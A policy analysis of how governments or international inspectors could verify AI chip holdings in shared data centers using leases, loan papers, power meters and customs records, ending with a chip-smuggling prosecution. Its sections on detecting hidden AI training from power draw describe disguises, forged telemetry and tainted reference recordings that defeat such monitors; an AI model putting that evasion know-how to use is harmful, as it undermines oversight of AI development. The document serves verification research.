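An authority that doubted an operator's list of tenants could ask to see the leases. These are fairly reliable about space, power and the length of the tenancy, because landlords and tenants write them to settle who pays for what, usually without arms control in mind. They contain little about chips, because the landlord doesn't pay for them.

| Document | Who has it | What it usually contains | What it usually omits |
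|---|---|---|---|
| Lease or master service agreement | Operator, tenant, often the building's lender | Contracting companies, megawatts, term, start date, guarantor, permitted use | Type and number of chips; the tenant's customers |
| Service order | Operator and tenant | Added space or power, and when it starts | The same |
| Sublease or license | Tenant and subtenant; the operator if the lease requires it | The next company in the chain | Companies further along |
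| Equipment loan papers | Borrower and lenders | Purchases, installation progress, sometimes the main customer | Machines bought without the loan |
| Public land record | Land registry or county office | Parties, land, often the term | Power and equipment |
| Securities filing | Anyone | Parties, megawatts and value of large deals | Redacted terms; most private companies' deals |

A retail customer may keep the same master agreement for years while signing a series of service orders, so an inspector who read only the master agreement could miss most of the customer's capacity. Morgan Lewis advises customers to consider negotiating rights to extra power or adjacent space, so the capacity in an early contract may be well below what the customer ends up using.

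### Reading the Ellendale lease

In the August 2025 lease that Applied Digital filed for Building 4 at Ellendale, the landlord is APLD ELN-02 C LLC and the tenant is CoreWeave. The landlord leases the land from another Applied Digital company under a ground lease dated two days earlier. The landlord's parent company guarantees its obligations, so an inspector can't use the guarantor's name to identify who backs the tenant.

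The six halls have a combined limit of 150 megawatts, enough for about 145,000 H100-equivalents at Denton's ratio. But each hall has its own start date, so perhaps only one would be in use on the day of an inspection. Applied Digital blacked out the target dates and the length of the initial term, leaving visible only the three options to extend by five years each. The most useful document for an inspector would be the notice the landlord sends when handing over a hall, because it confirms the actual start date.

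The lease doesn't show how full the halls are, since the base rent depends on contracted power. CoreWeave also wouldn't save rent by ending the lease early, because it would still owe all the base rent for the remaining years.

The published text of the lease also names none of CoreWeave's customers, although it has a defined term for them, "Tenant Space Customer". CoreWeave confirms that neither it nor its affiliates are under US sanctions, but makes no such statement about its customers.

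A government could obtain some of the missing information. US securities rules let a company black out terms that are immaterial and that it treats as private, and leave out attached schedules. Applied Digital agreed to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) any omitted schedule on request.

Filings also appear quickly. Applied Digital announced the lease the day after signing it and filed the text within a week. Even a short notice can contain much of what an authority needs. For example, TeraWulf (2025) reported that its subsidiary Akela Data had leased premises at Lake Mariner to Fluidstack USA I, with more than 200 megawatts to be delivered in two phases in 2026.

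However, securities filings cover only some companies, and mainly their largest deals. Even a publicly listed landlord may leave its tenant's name out of the announcement, as Hut 8 did with its Texas lease.

### Names that lead to more names

The company on a lease can change for reasons unrelated to the hardware. In March 2026, CoreWeave refinanced debt connected with two other Ellendale buildings. According to Applied Digital, the refinanced debt received a credit rating of A3, compared with BB for CoreWeave itself. As part of the deal, a CoreWeave financing subsidiary became the tenant of two of the four halls in a 100-megawatt building, while CoreWeave kept the other two. CoreWeave's lease of the transferred halls is suspended and will resume when the subsidiary's lease ends.

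An authority that tracked tenants by name would have seen a new company take over half the halls, even though the refinancing didn't require moving any chips. It could also miss a change of end user, because the lease can stay in the same name. CoreWeave says one of its newer loans lets it rent capacity to other customers when the first contracts run out.

The March documents refer to the subsidiary's "Colocation Customer" without naming it. In the Building 4 lease, that term means a customer that installs its own computers. If the term means the same here, the customer may own machines in the halls. But the subsidiary also took on an equipment loan, which suggests that it owns machines itself. An inspector would need both the customer contract and the loan papers to determine who owns the machines.

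The site in Abernathy, Texas, has a longer chain of leases. An agreement filed with TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* shows that a subsidiary of Aligned Data Centers owns the land and leases part of it to a company called FS AB LLC. FS AB subleases data center space to Fluidstack USA III, which may have colocation customers of its own. Google has agreed to provide financial support. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025) describes the site's user as "a global hyperscale AI platform developing frontier-scale foundation models". Neither document names the company whose models will run there.

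A landlord often has the right to learn about a subtenant. For most subleases at Ellendale, CoreWeave must request consent and supply the subtenant's name and address, the main terms, certified financial statements and, if the landlord reasonably asks, details of direct and indirect ownership. (The ownership question is there for tax reasons, since a real estate investment trust has to watch who pays it rent.)

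None of this applies when CoreWeave lets a customer install its own computers under a colocation agreement. Under the lease, such an agreement does not grant "a leasehold interest". The landlord could therefore have detailed records on a subtenant that occupies a small part of a hall, but none on a colocation customer that occupies the rest.

Retail contracts are harder to track because there are so many of them. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers, according to Shah and Feldman, but a much smaller share of computing capacity, which implies many small sites. Equinix alone has more than 10,000 customers, typically on terms of a few years. One lease covers Building 4's 150 megawatts, but the same power could supply 30,000 cabinets at 5 kilowatts each, possibly under thousands of contracts, many of which would expire or change every year.

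Leases could fill only part of the gap in what operators know. For a large hall, they are good evidence of who signed the lease with the operator and how much power that party is allowed to use. An authority could use them to catch an operator that left a tenant off its return, but not a tenant that understated its chips.

### Why lenders and guarantors may know more

A lender whose loan is secured by chips has a strong reason to ask what the borrower bought and whether it is working, and can withhold the next part of the loan until it gets an answer. US regulators have had no comparable leverage over data center tenants. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers, but Shah and Feldman describe that effort as effectively dead.

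CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for up to $3.1 billion, suggests what information lenders receive. Its attachments include a schedule of purchase orders, a GPU depreciation spreadsheet, and forms for an operating report and a "construction and installation report". It also provides for an approved technical advisor, whose name CoreWeave removed before publication. If the reports are as detailed as their titles suggest, the lenders have something close to a hardware inventory.

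Loan papers can also identify the end user. Boardroom Alpha, a website that reproduces company filings, carries a CoreWeave loan document that refers to "bare metal compute services for OpenAI" and to Dell GPU servers. ("Bare metal" means the customer gets whole physical servers to itself.) The Ellendale lease identifies neither the end user nor the server hardware.

A data centre's lenders may hear about a change of tenant before the public does. Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in February 2026 that it had replaced a tenant in Malaysia, and the news became public in April through Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

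Guarantors have similar reasons to ask questions. At Abernathy, Google must receive immediate notice if Fluidstack pays late, and the companies agreed to work toward giving it a live view of a custodial account. If Fluidstack stopped paying for good and no replacement tenant could be found, Google would have to choose between taking over the sublease and paying a termination fee to let it end. During the first six years, it could choose the fee only if the equipment installed in the building was capable of drawing less than half of an agreed amount of power. (The published form leaves that amount blank.)

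A very large bill could therefore depend on how much equipment is in the building, and Google would have 30 days to verify that the conditions for its choice had been met. The test concerns power rather than chips, but it is much closer to an inventory than the rent clauses are.

Lenders track only the machines they finance, so if a tenant paid cash for smuggled chips, no lender would have a record of them. The borrower writes many of the reports, and the lender has little reason to keep tracking the machines once the loan is repaid. Still, lenders have a legal reason to be careful, because General Prohibition Ten applies to them as well as to landlords. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) points out that the prohibition can reach institutions that don't think of themselves as exporters. A bank that had read the purchase orders would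 find it harder to claim it didn't know about a violation.

### A register of data center leases

A government could collect the useful parts of these contracts in a register. Each entry would list the landlord, tenant and guarantor, the address and hall, the megawatts, and the start and end dates. The landlord and tenant would both confirm the entry and report any change within, say, 30 days.

The register would have to cover any contract that gives a company space and power for its own computers, whatever the contract is called. If it covered only leases, it would miss CoreWeave's colocation agreements and the licenses that Equinix gives its retail customers. Tenants would also have to report every company they let into their space. The Ellendale notice for subleases is a good model, and the only real change needed would be removing the exception for colocation customers.

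Some landlords restrict subletting in advance. Law Insider's *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025), between Texas Tech University and the developer Fermi, has one attachment listing permitted subtenants for the first phase and another setting requirements for subleases.

The threshold is harder to choose. US export guidance from May 2025 recommends additional scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts, according to Morgan Lewis. Using that threshold would keep the register short, but it would leave out a 9-megawatt tenant, which could run more than ten times the computing power that triggers the November 2026 remote-access rule.

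One megawatt looks like a better cutoff for the register. It is close to the power needed by the 758 H100s that cross the rule's threshold. Digital Realty also separates its smaller and larger leases at one megawatt, so most retail contracts would be exempt. The register should add up leases held by companies under common control. Otherwise, a tenant could avoid it by leasing twenty 900-kilowatt halls through separate companies. No register of large leases would be enough for a treaty limit of 16 H100s, though.

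Property law offers partial precedents. In England and Wales, a lease of more than seven years must go on the land register, and anyone can buy a copy of the lease, although the parties can apply to withhold commercially sensitive passages. An overseas company must disclose its beneficial owners before it can register such a lease. In the United States, foreign holders of farmland must report leases of ten years or more to the Department of Agriculture.

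American county records are less complete because recording a lease is often optional. At Ellendale, either the landlord or the tenant may record the lease or a short memorandum of it. A memorandum is mainly used to give buyers and lenders notice that a tenant has rights in the property, and it need not include the tenant's power capacity in megawatts.

Disclosure of beneficial owners would help most with obscure tenants. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so a new Delaware company could lease a data hall without appearing in the Treasury's ownership database. A lease register could collect the owners' names directly.

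However, ownership records may not show who uses the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data center on behalf of Alibaba. If Alibaba was only a customer, a list of Speedmatrix's owners would not have included it.

A register would also make it easier to act on a blacklist. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia has advised operators not to lease space to seven companies blacklisted by the United States. With a register, officials could look up which of the seven had contracts in their own names.

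Landlords and tenants might fail to register their contracts. Fines would help, but making unregistered contracts unenforceable in court may be more effective. A landlord that couldn't sue for its rent would have trouble borrowing against it, so its bank would probably insist on registration. This wouldn't deter a landlord and tenant that belonged to the same corporate group and didn't need to borrow.

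### What a foreign verifier could read

An international inspector has no automatic right to see a private contract. A treaty binds the governments that join it, so each government would have to pass a law requiring companies to hand over the relevant terms. The law should also explicitly authorize disclosure to the international body. Otherwise, a company could argue that its confidentiality clause allowed it to disclose the terms only to its own government.

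Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants, and the US law that implements the convention keeps financial and pricing data out of inspections unless the convention requires them. A similar rule would suit leases, because a verifier doesn't need to know the rent. Applied Digital has already published the megawatts and blacked out the price, but an AI agreement would also have to require the dates.

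A government could send verifiers an extract of a lease that gives the parties, location, power, dates and any subtenants, but omits rent, penalties and service terms. If the verifiers doubted the extract, the government could let them read the original at the company's office without taking copies.

Loan reports would be more sensitive, since they may show what a company paid for its chips and how much its main customer pays to use them. Banks in several countries may also hold them. Thirteen financial institutions, including French, German and Japanese ones, arranged CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan, and some may owe their clients secrecy under their own national laws. Requiring the borrower to produce its copy would be simpler.

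## What power contracts and meter readings show

A lease states how much power a tenant may use, and electricity records can show how much it actually uses. A hall full of AI chips needs a large supply of electricity to run. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include power monitoring as a way to detect hidden sites. In a colocation building, how useful a reading is depends heavily on which meter it comes from.

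### From the grid to the rack

The utility delivers power to the site at high voltage and measures the total with a billing meter. The operator's transformers and backup batteries feed distribution units, which supply a hall, a cage or a row of racks. Power strips in each rack feed the servers. Every stage can have a meter, and different companies hold the records.

| Record | Who has it | What it usually contains | What it omits |
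|---|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | Utility and its customer, usually the operator | Site, maximum megawatts, dates, price | The tenants |
| Billing meter | Utility and its customer | Energy use of the whole site, often every 15 to 60 minutes | The split between tenants, and between computing and cooling |
| Meter for a hall or cage | Operator; the tenant may see the total on its bill | One tenant's use | The split between AI chips and other equipment |
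| Rack readings | Operator or tenant, depending on who owns the power strips | Use of each rack | Model and number of chips |
| Server and chip readings | Tenant | Power and activity of each chip | Machines the tenant leaves out |

A site with many tenants usually has one grid connection and one electricity contract, so the operator buys electricity for the whole building and charges the tenants for their share. The utility normally sends the operator a single bill and has no business reason to learn the tenants' names.

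A tenant that leases a powered shell may have its own contract with the utility. In a single-tenant building, the site's meter reading minus the power used for cooling gives a good idea of how much power the tenant uses. A site with its own gas turbines may buy little power from the grid, so the utility's records would understate its load.

The operator's meters are more useful because they record each tenant's electricity use separately. A wholesale operator normally needs these readings to bill its tenants. Metering is less complete in retail colocation, since some customers pay a fixed fee.

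Sources differ on how much data center operators know about individual racks. According to *WattScope* (2023), a paper on monitoring software, data centers already collect server and rack readings for billing and managing heat. But Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, write that colocation sites often have limited visibility at that level. Both are probably right, but about different kinds of data centers. A company that owns its racks can easily meter them, while a colocation operator's meters may stop where the tenant's equipment begins.

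### Contracted power and actual use

Core Scientific's 394 megawatts of power at Denton must cover cooling and any future growth as well as CoreWeave's 260 megawatts. Neither figure is a meter reading. An authority that treated all 394 megawatts as computing would overestimate the amount of hardware by about half.

Tenants often pay for power they don't use. A new hall may take months to fill, but under many leases the tenant's bill is much the same in the meantime. How much power goes unused also depends on the type of work. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from cloud data centers in which machines training AI models left only about 3% of their power allowance unused at the peak, while machines answering users' requests left about 21%. By those figures, a full 25-megawatt hall at Ellendale could peak at about 24 megawatts if it were training models, or just under 20 if it were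 answering requests.

A tenant's contracted power capacity limits how much hardware it can run at once. The highest meter reading over several months shows roughly how much hardware must be there, because something had to use that power. Neither figure accounts for chips that are in a storeroom or switched off.

### How many chips 18 megawatts could feed

The manufacturer's rating for a server with eight H100s is 10.2 kilowatts, according to Vercellino and colleagues. The chips account for at most 5.6 of those, at the 700 watts each given in *EnergAIzer* (2026), a paper on estimating chips' power use. The rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Dividing 10.2 by eight gives 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so a computing load of 18 megawatts could feed:

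18,000 kW ÷ 1.275 kW = 14,118, or about 14,100 H100s.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses nearly the same ratio, putting 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts.

Newer chips need more power each. Nvidia's GB200 racks hold 72 chips and draw about 120 to 132 kilowatts, according to suppliers. At 132 kilowatts per rack, 18 megawatts could power 136 racks, or about 9,800 chips. The same power could run more H100s, but they would provide less computing. At roughly 36,000 TPP each, the figure for a B200, the 9,800 chips would match about 22,000 H100s. An inspector who knew only the power would therefore not know how many chips or how much computing to expect.

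The count also changes with the assumptions about everything else in the building:

| What the 18 megawatts covers | Chips it could feed |
|---|---|
| H100 servers only, at the rated 10.2 kW | 14,100 H100s |
| H100 servers only, at a measured peak of 8.4 kW | 17,100 H100s |
| The whole site, with 10% going to cooling and losses | 12,700 H100s |
| The whole site, with another 10% of the computing load going to storage and networking | 11,400 H100s |
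| 72-chip racks only, at 132 kW | 9,800 newer chips |
| 72-chip racks only, at 120 kW | 10,800 newer chips |

The 8.4-kilowatt figure comes from tests that Vercellino and colleagues cite, in which researchers trained an image classifier and a language model on H100 servers. Allowing 10% for cooling and losses is optimistic, because Vercellino and colleagues say computing takes at most 90% of a site's load. The share for storage and networking is an assumption.

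Even if everyone agrees that the chips are H100s, the estimate is uncertain by about 20% in either direction. Idle machines add to the error. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, an idle A100 (an older Nvidia chip) drew 63 to 96 watts. An A100 can draw about 370 watts under a training load, so a reading from a quiet week could miss most of the hardware. A tenant can also lower the power limit on its chips and run more of them, a little more slowly, on the same supply.

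These errors are large enough to hide undeclared chips. For example, a tenant might have 12,000 H100s but declare only 10,000. An inspector who used the manufacturer's rating would expect the declared chips to draw up to 12.75 megawatts. At the measured peak, all 12,000 would draw 12.6 megawatts, so the meter reading would be consistent with the false declaration even if every hidden chip was running. Power readings can expose a tenant that declares only half its chips, but probably not one that leaves out a sixth of them.

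Small clusters are even harder to detect from a building's power meter. The 758 H100s that reach the TPP threshold in the remote-access rule fit in 95 servers, which need 969 kilowatts, about the load of an ordinary 1-megawatt wholesale suite. Five of the newer racks would cross the threshold at about 660 kilowatts. A 1-megawatt suite is only 2% of the load in a 50-megawatt building, and cooling could easily add more than that on a hot afternoon, so a meter on the suite itself would be needed to help detect the cluster.

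Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 megawatt as a possible threshold for registering data centers, and cite an estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of sites would exceed it. The draft superintelligence treaty sets a limit of 16 H100s, which is two servers drawing about 20 kilowatts, a load that only a rack or cage meter could detect.

### Telling AI training from other computing

How a tenant's power draw varies over time can also indicate what the chips are doing. It wouldn't reveal the number of chips, but it could contradict a tenant's claim to be hosting websites. In each step of training, the chips compute, exchange results and update the model. In a large cluster they do this together, about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls at the same pace. The load is usually less regular during inference, when a finished model answers requests.

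Sensors close to the chip give the best results. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it.

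The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. They tested the software on each of four types of disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught at least 99% of cases for three types, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a test that detects when the model updates raised the rate for the fourth type to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

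*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that needs no probe because it uses nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, its accuracy averaged 98.2% across twenty families of disguise but fell to 42.6% against the hardest one. In a colocation building, the bigger problem is that the tenant controls the software that passes on the readings, and could forge them or replay old ones.

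It may be easier to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that does this on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that it was scored on, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

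However, the monitor relied on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left permitted work out of the recording altogether, the monitor raised almost constant alarms, which at least revealed the mistake. When idle time was missing from only part of the recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no warning. An operator that secretly trained a model during the reference recording could also prevent the monitor from detecting such training later. Verifiers would have to supervise that recording closely.

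Measuring every chip in an 18-megawatt hall of H100s would take about 14,100 probes, all inside the tenant's servers. Baker and colleagues note that measuring individual chips may require altering the servers, while a few standard meters may be enough for a whole site. These meters are less precise because they also measure power used by other equipment, but an operator could install them without touching a tenant's machines.

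*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated power data to test how well a site-level meter might detect training. The method looks for the once-a-second rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Only one of the eight disguises tested was consistently effective. Its strongest version hid training in 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87% of runs. In small experiments, that version needed 93% more computing to train a model to the same standard. The experiments do not show whether the increase would be similar for the largest models.

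A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute sample would produce about three false alarms a day from every meter, since a day has 288 samples. The day-long test combines the samples and reduces the rate to about 0.1% per test. An authority that ran a new test on 1,000 halls every day would still have about one false alarm a day to investigate, which seems manageable.

Detecting training from power use requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A billing meter that records one figure every 15 minutes is 1,800 times too slow. An authority would therefore have to install new meters and could not search old bills for past training.

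It is less clear how well the method would work in a building shared by unrelated tenants, which the researchers did not simulate. In their main simulation, one job took 90% of the power for AI work. The method still worked when they cut that share to 20%, but smaller AI jobs made up the rest. They warn that some non-AI programs, some kinds of inference and the power controls built into chips can produce a similar rhythm. Permitted fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model) could also trigger an alarm. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth the rhythm away, and an operator might install them simply to protect the grid.

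Total energy use is even weaker evidence of how much computing took place, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format and the data. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues tested this on A100s. One run did hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity in the declared number format while using the same energy as an honest run. In theory, the meter could not rule out 116%. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format.)

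The limit falls to about 6% only if, among other assumptions, verifiers can observe the chip's clock speed and repeat the declared work on their own hardware. Nobody can yet deploy a reliable way to observe the clock. The analysis also gives no limit for a whole data center.

When used to check a hardware declaration, these methods are best at testing a claim that a hall contains no AI training. Site-level results from a real building would make the case for them much stronger, and Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study.

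### Should AI chips have buildings of their own?

Scher and Thiergart propose housing AI hardware separately from other computing. (They call mixing the two "colocation", another use of the word.) They argue that a building's total power draw would be useless as a check if the building also housed power-hungry non-AI computing. A government might also need to cut power to a site in an emergency, and in a shared building that could shut down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. They estimate that separation could take one to two years, assuming political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks.

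The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks states to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, but its commentary says that rearranging existing sites could be more trouble than monitoring them as they are. Small clusters would still have to move to monitored sites.

The argument about power readings is sound if the only meter is the utility's, but much weaker if each tenant has its own. Suppose a building has one tenant with 18 megawatts of AI servers and another with 7 megawatts of ordinary ones. The utility's meter would show 25 megawatts plus cooling, but the operator's meters would show the two loads separately. German operators currently have to give each customer a figure for its own load.

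Tenant meters don't help when one tenant mixes AI chips with other machines in the same hall. *WattScope*'s software can split a combined server reading among applications, often with an error below 10%, but this would be harder if the tenant were trying to disguise a load. Requiring the tenant to put its AI racks on separate circuits with their own meter would be simpler. An inspector would get much of what a separate building would provide, and an official could cut off those circuits without affecting the other tenants. Scher and Thiergart describe unplugging only the AI servers and using cameras to confirm it.

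The operator owns the tenants' meters, so an inspector should check their readings against the utility's meter. If the site draws 60 megawatts and the tenants' meters add up to 48, cooling and electrical losses have to account for the other 12. If cooling and losses normally take only 6, the remaining 6 could be powering about 4,700 undeclared H100s. A separate meter on the cooling would remove most of the uncertainty. To pass this check, an operator hiding a tenant would have to falsify the cooling figures or add the hidden load to another tenant's reading, and that tenant could object to its bill.

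Chip numbers would be hard to estimate from power use even if AI hardware had its own building. Scher and Thiergart point out that comparing expected and actual power is difficult when a site has both old and new chips. A building with only AI hardware could use the same 18 megawatts to run 14,100 H100s, 9,800 newer chips or some combination.

Relocation would also cost far more than metering a hall. A 25-megawatt hall could hold about 19,600 H100s. Assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, each month out of service would cost about $28 million, and the tenant might still owe years of rent on the old hall. The new building would also need a grid connection, which can take years to get.

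Many of the largest AI halls are already in single-tenant buildings, so the rule would mostly affect smaller clusters. Moving two servers out of a hospital's cage costs little, but the hospital may want them close to its data. A reasonable compromise would be to require separate buildings for large new AI sites, where designers can plan for them, and separate circuits and meters everywhere else.

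### Utility contracts and new reporting duties

Outsiders often can't read the contract between a utility and a data center. In October 2026, Alabama adopted new policies for data centers, which it had treated like any other large industrial customer. Pillion (2026) reported in *Alabama’s New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark* that nearly all observers saw an improvement. But several groups objected to the rules for contracts with Alabama Power, the state's largest electric utility. Monika Gerhart, of a regional renewable energy trade group, complained that the most important numbers remained secret.

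Texas law lets even city-owned utilities, such as Denton's, withhold competitive information. Companies have understandable reasons to keep power contracts secret, since a contract can reveal their electricity price and growth plans.

A verifier needs the customer's name, the site, the maximum load, the dates when more power becomes available, and the meter readings. As with a lease, it does not need the price. A law could require utilities to supply this information on the same terms as the lease extracts. The power contract would also give useful early warning, because an operator usually has to arrange a large supply years before any chips arrive.

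Grid operators increasingly want similar information for their own reasons. Vercellino and colleagues describe a 2024 incident in Virginia in which 1.5 gigawatts of data center load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds of a power line fault. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, customers requesting a new connection of 75 megawatts or more must tell the utility whether they are seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state and give details of their backup generators.

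Those thresholds are better suited to managing the grid than to an agreement on AI. A 75-megawatt site could run more than 50,000 H100s, so a tenant with 758 would be far below the threshold. And the customer that reports may be the colocation operator, which doesn't have to list its tenants. The EU's energy returns have a much lower threshold, but they don't name tenants either.

Changing the grid forms would be fairly easy. A utility could ask each large customer whether it rents space to others. Those that do would have to list every tenant with at least 1 megawatt and give the highest load each one reached that year. Operators already have most of those figures for their invoices. The utility could not verify each tenant's figure, but it could check that the figures are consistent with the total on its own meter.

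## What import and export records show

Trade records are more specific than electricity records, which show roughly how much hardware a hall could be running but not which chips it holds or where they came from. Most AI chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data center. The sellers, carriers and governments along the way keep records, but most of those records end before the chips reach a rack.

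### From the factory to the rack

Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a server with eight H100s for a neocloud that rents a cage in Johor. The server would normally leave these records:

| Step | Record | Who has it | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips leave the factory | Sales record, with the chips' identity numbers | Chip company | Model, quantity, the server maker that bought them |
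| Assembly | Build record, with the server's serial number | Server maker | Which chips are in which server; the customer |
| Export | Export filing | Exporting government | Seller, recipient, goods code, value, destination country |
| Permission | License, if the law requires one | Licensing agency | Stated end user, quantity, conditions |
| Transport | Bill of lading (or air waybill) | Carrier | Sender, recipient, number of packages, weight, ports |
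| Import | Customs entry | Importing government | Importer, goods code, value, quantity, country of origin |
| Last leg | Delivery note | Trucking company and recipient | Street address, packages, signature |

Only the chip company and the server maker can reliably link particular chips to a particular server. The delivery note may give the server's serial number and the building, and the operator's freight booking may give the cage, as Equinix's does. To connect a chip with a cage, an investigator would have to match records from the chip company and the server maker with the delivery note and the freight booking.

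The US export filing is an entry in the government's Automated Export System. The Census Bureau's *List of Elements Collected in the Automated Export System* includes the seller's name and an indicator of whether the seller or the final recipient owns at least 10% of the other. That would help a verifier tell a real sale from a transfer within a corporate group.

The destination country is less dependable. If the shipment has an export license, the filer gives the country on the license. Otherwise, under US federal regulations (eCFR), the filer gives the country that the seller or its agent knew of at the time of export. An honest filing that names Malaysia can therefore be wrong a month later.

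Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security also exempts re-exporters and companies exporting from abroad from the filing steps. The server in the example would leave from Taiwan, so it would probably have no US export filing, even though US law controls its chips, and a verifier would need Taiwan's records instead.

A license file can contain much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, requires applicants to describe the recipient's physical security and to list remote end users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or have an ultimate parent there. Few other trade records name the people who will use the chips. But the rule covers only exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and license files don't exist for shipments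 that need no license.

### What a customs entry contains

When servers are imported, the importer declares its identity and the type, quantity, value and country of origin of the goods. The customs entry doesn't usually give the model or number of chips, the serial numbers, or the building where the servers will be installed. The country of origin is generally where the server was assembled, so a server from a Mexican factory would count as Mexican whatever chips it contained.

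The goods code is too broad to identify AI hardware. Customs authorities worldwide share a system of six-digit codes, and the one for processing units (8471.50) covers both AI servers and ordinary web servers. Chips already mounted on boards may enter under the code for computer parts (8473.30), which also covers memory modules. Countries can add digits of their own, so a government could create a separate code for AI servers without waiting for an international revision. Customs officers would still have to check that importers used it, and they currently have little financial reason to check because many countries charge no duty on computers under a 1996 trade agreement.

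Price is a better clue. US prosecutors have described an order for 27 AI servers worth about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, many times the price of an ordinary server. An analyst could search customs data for entries with a similar value per unit.

This method works less well when an order mixes different kinds of servers. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged scheme in which the defendants used Thai companies as the supposed buyers of 750 servers, for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed an export license. Someone who saw the average price of $227,000 and assumed that every server held eight such chips would count 6,000 chips, but 600 servers with eight each would hold 4,800.

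The importer is often a distributor or the server maker's local subsidiary. A foreign neocloud with no company in the country may pay a local firm to import its servers. A distributor may import 500 servers at once and sell them to several tenants over the following months. In that case, the customs entry traces the servers only as far as the distributor's warehouse, and an authority would need the distributor's sales records and delivery notes to find out which tenants received them.

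Sometimes the importer is the neocloud itself. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that records from ImportGenius, one of the private companies that sell copies of shipping records, listed Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as an importer of Nvidia hardware. Even then, the entry would identify a company and a country but not a data hall.

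Governments could improve customs entries at little cost by requiring importers of any server with controlled chips to give the chip model, the number of chips, the serial numbers and the installation address. The server maker already has the first three. A distributor that has not yet found a buyer could give its warehouse address and update the entry when it sells the machine.

### The case against Greg Lui

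A more detailed entry would help only if the importer filled it in truthfully. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California company called Earthmade Computer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a three-count indictment accusing him of smuggling servers with advanced chips to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade offers other companies' servers and appears to resell several Nvidia products. A manufacturer that sold to Earthmade would therefore list a reseller as the buyer in its records.

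Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others gave US manufacturers false documents about who would use the servers and where. They allegedly sent the servers to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to China required a license, but exports to those countries did not. According to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), Lui allegedly placed the order for 27 servers in January 2024 and arranged shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that order's price per server, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips at eight per server.

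If the prosecutors are right, the paperwork described the goods accurately but gave a false destination. The packing list for the 27 servers indicated that they held chips that could not go to China without a license. An inspector who opened the crates in Kuala Lumpur would presumably have found what the list described.

Payment records or an exchange of information between the two governments might have exposed the false end users sooner than customs data. A data center company buying servers for its own use would normally pay for them itself. But from January to October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). In March of that year, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

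No court has yet tested these allegations. According to IANS, the FBI's claim that Lui sold technology to the Chinese government is also unproven. But chip smuggling in general is well established. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology out of the United States, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

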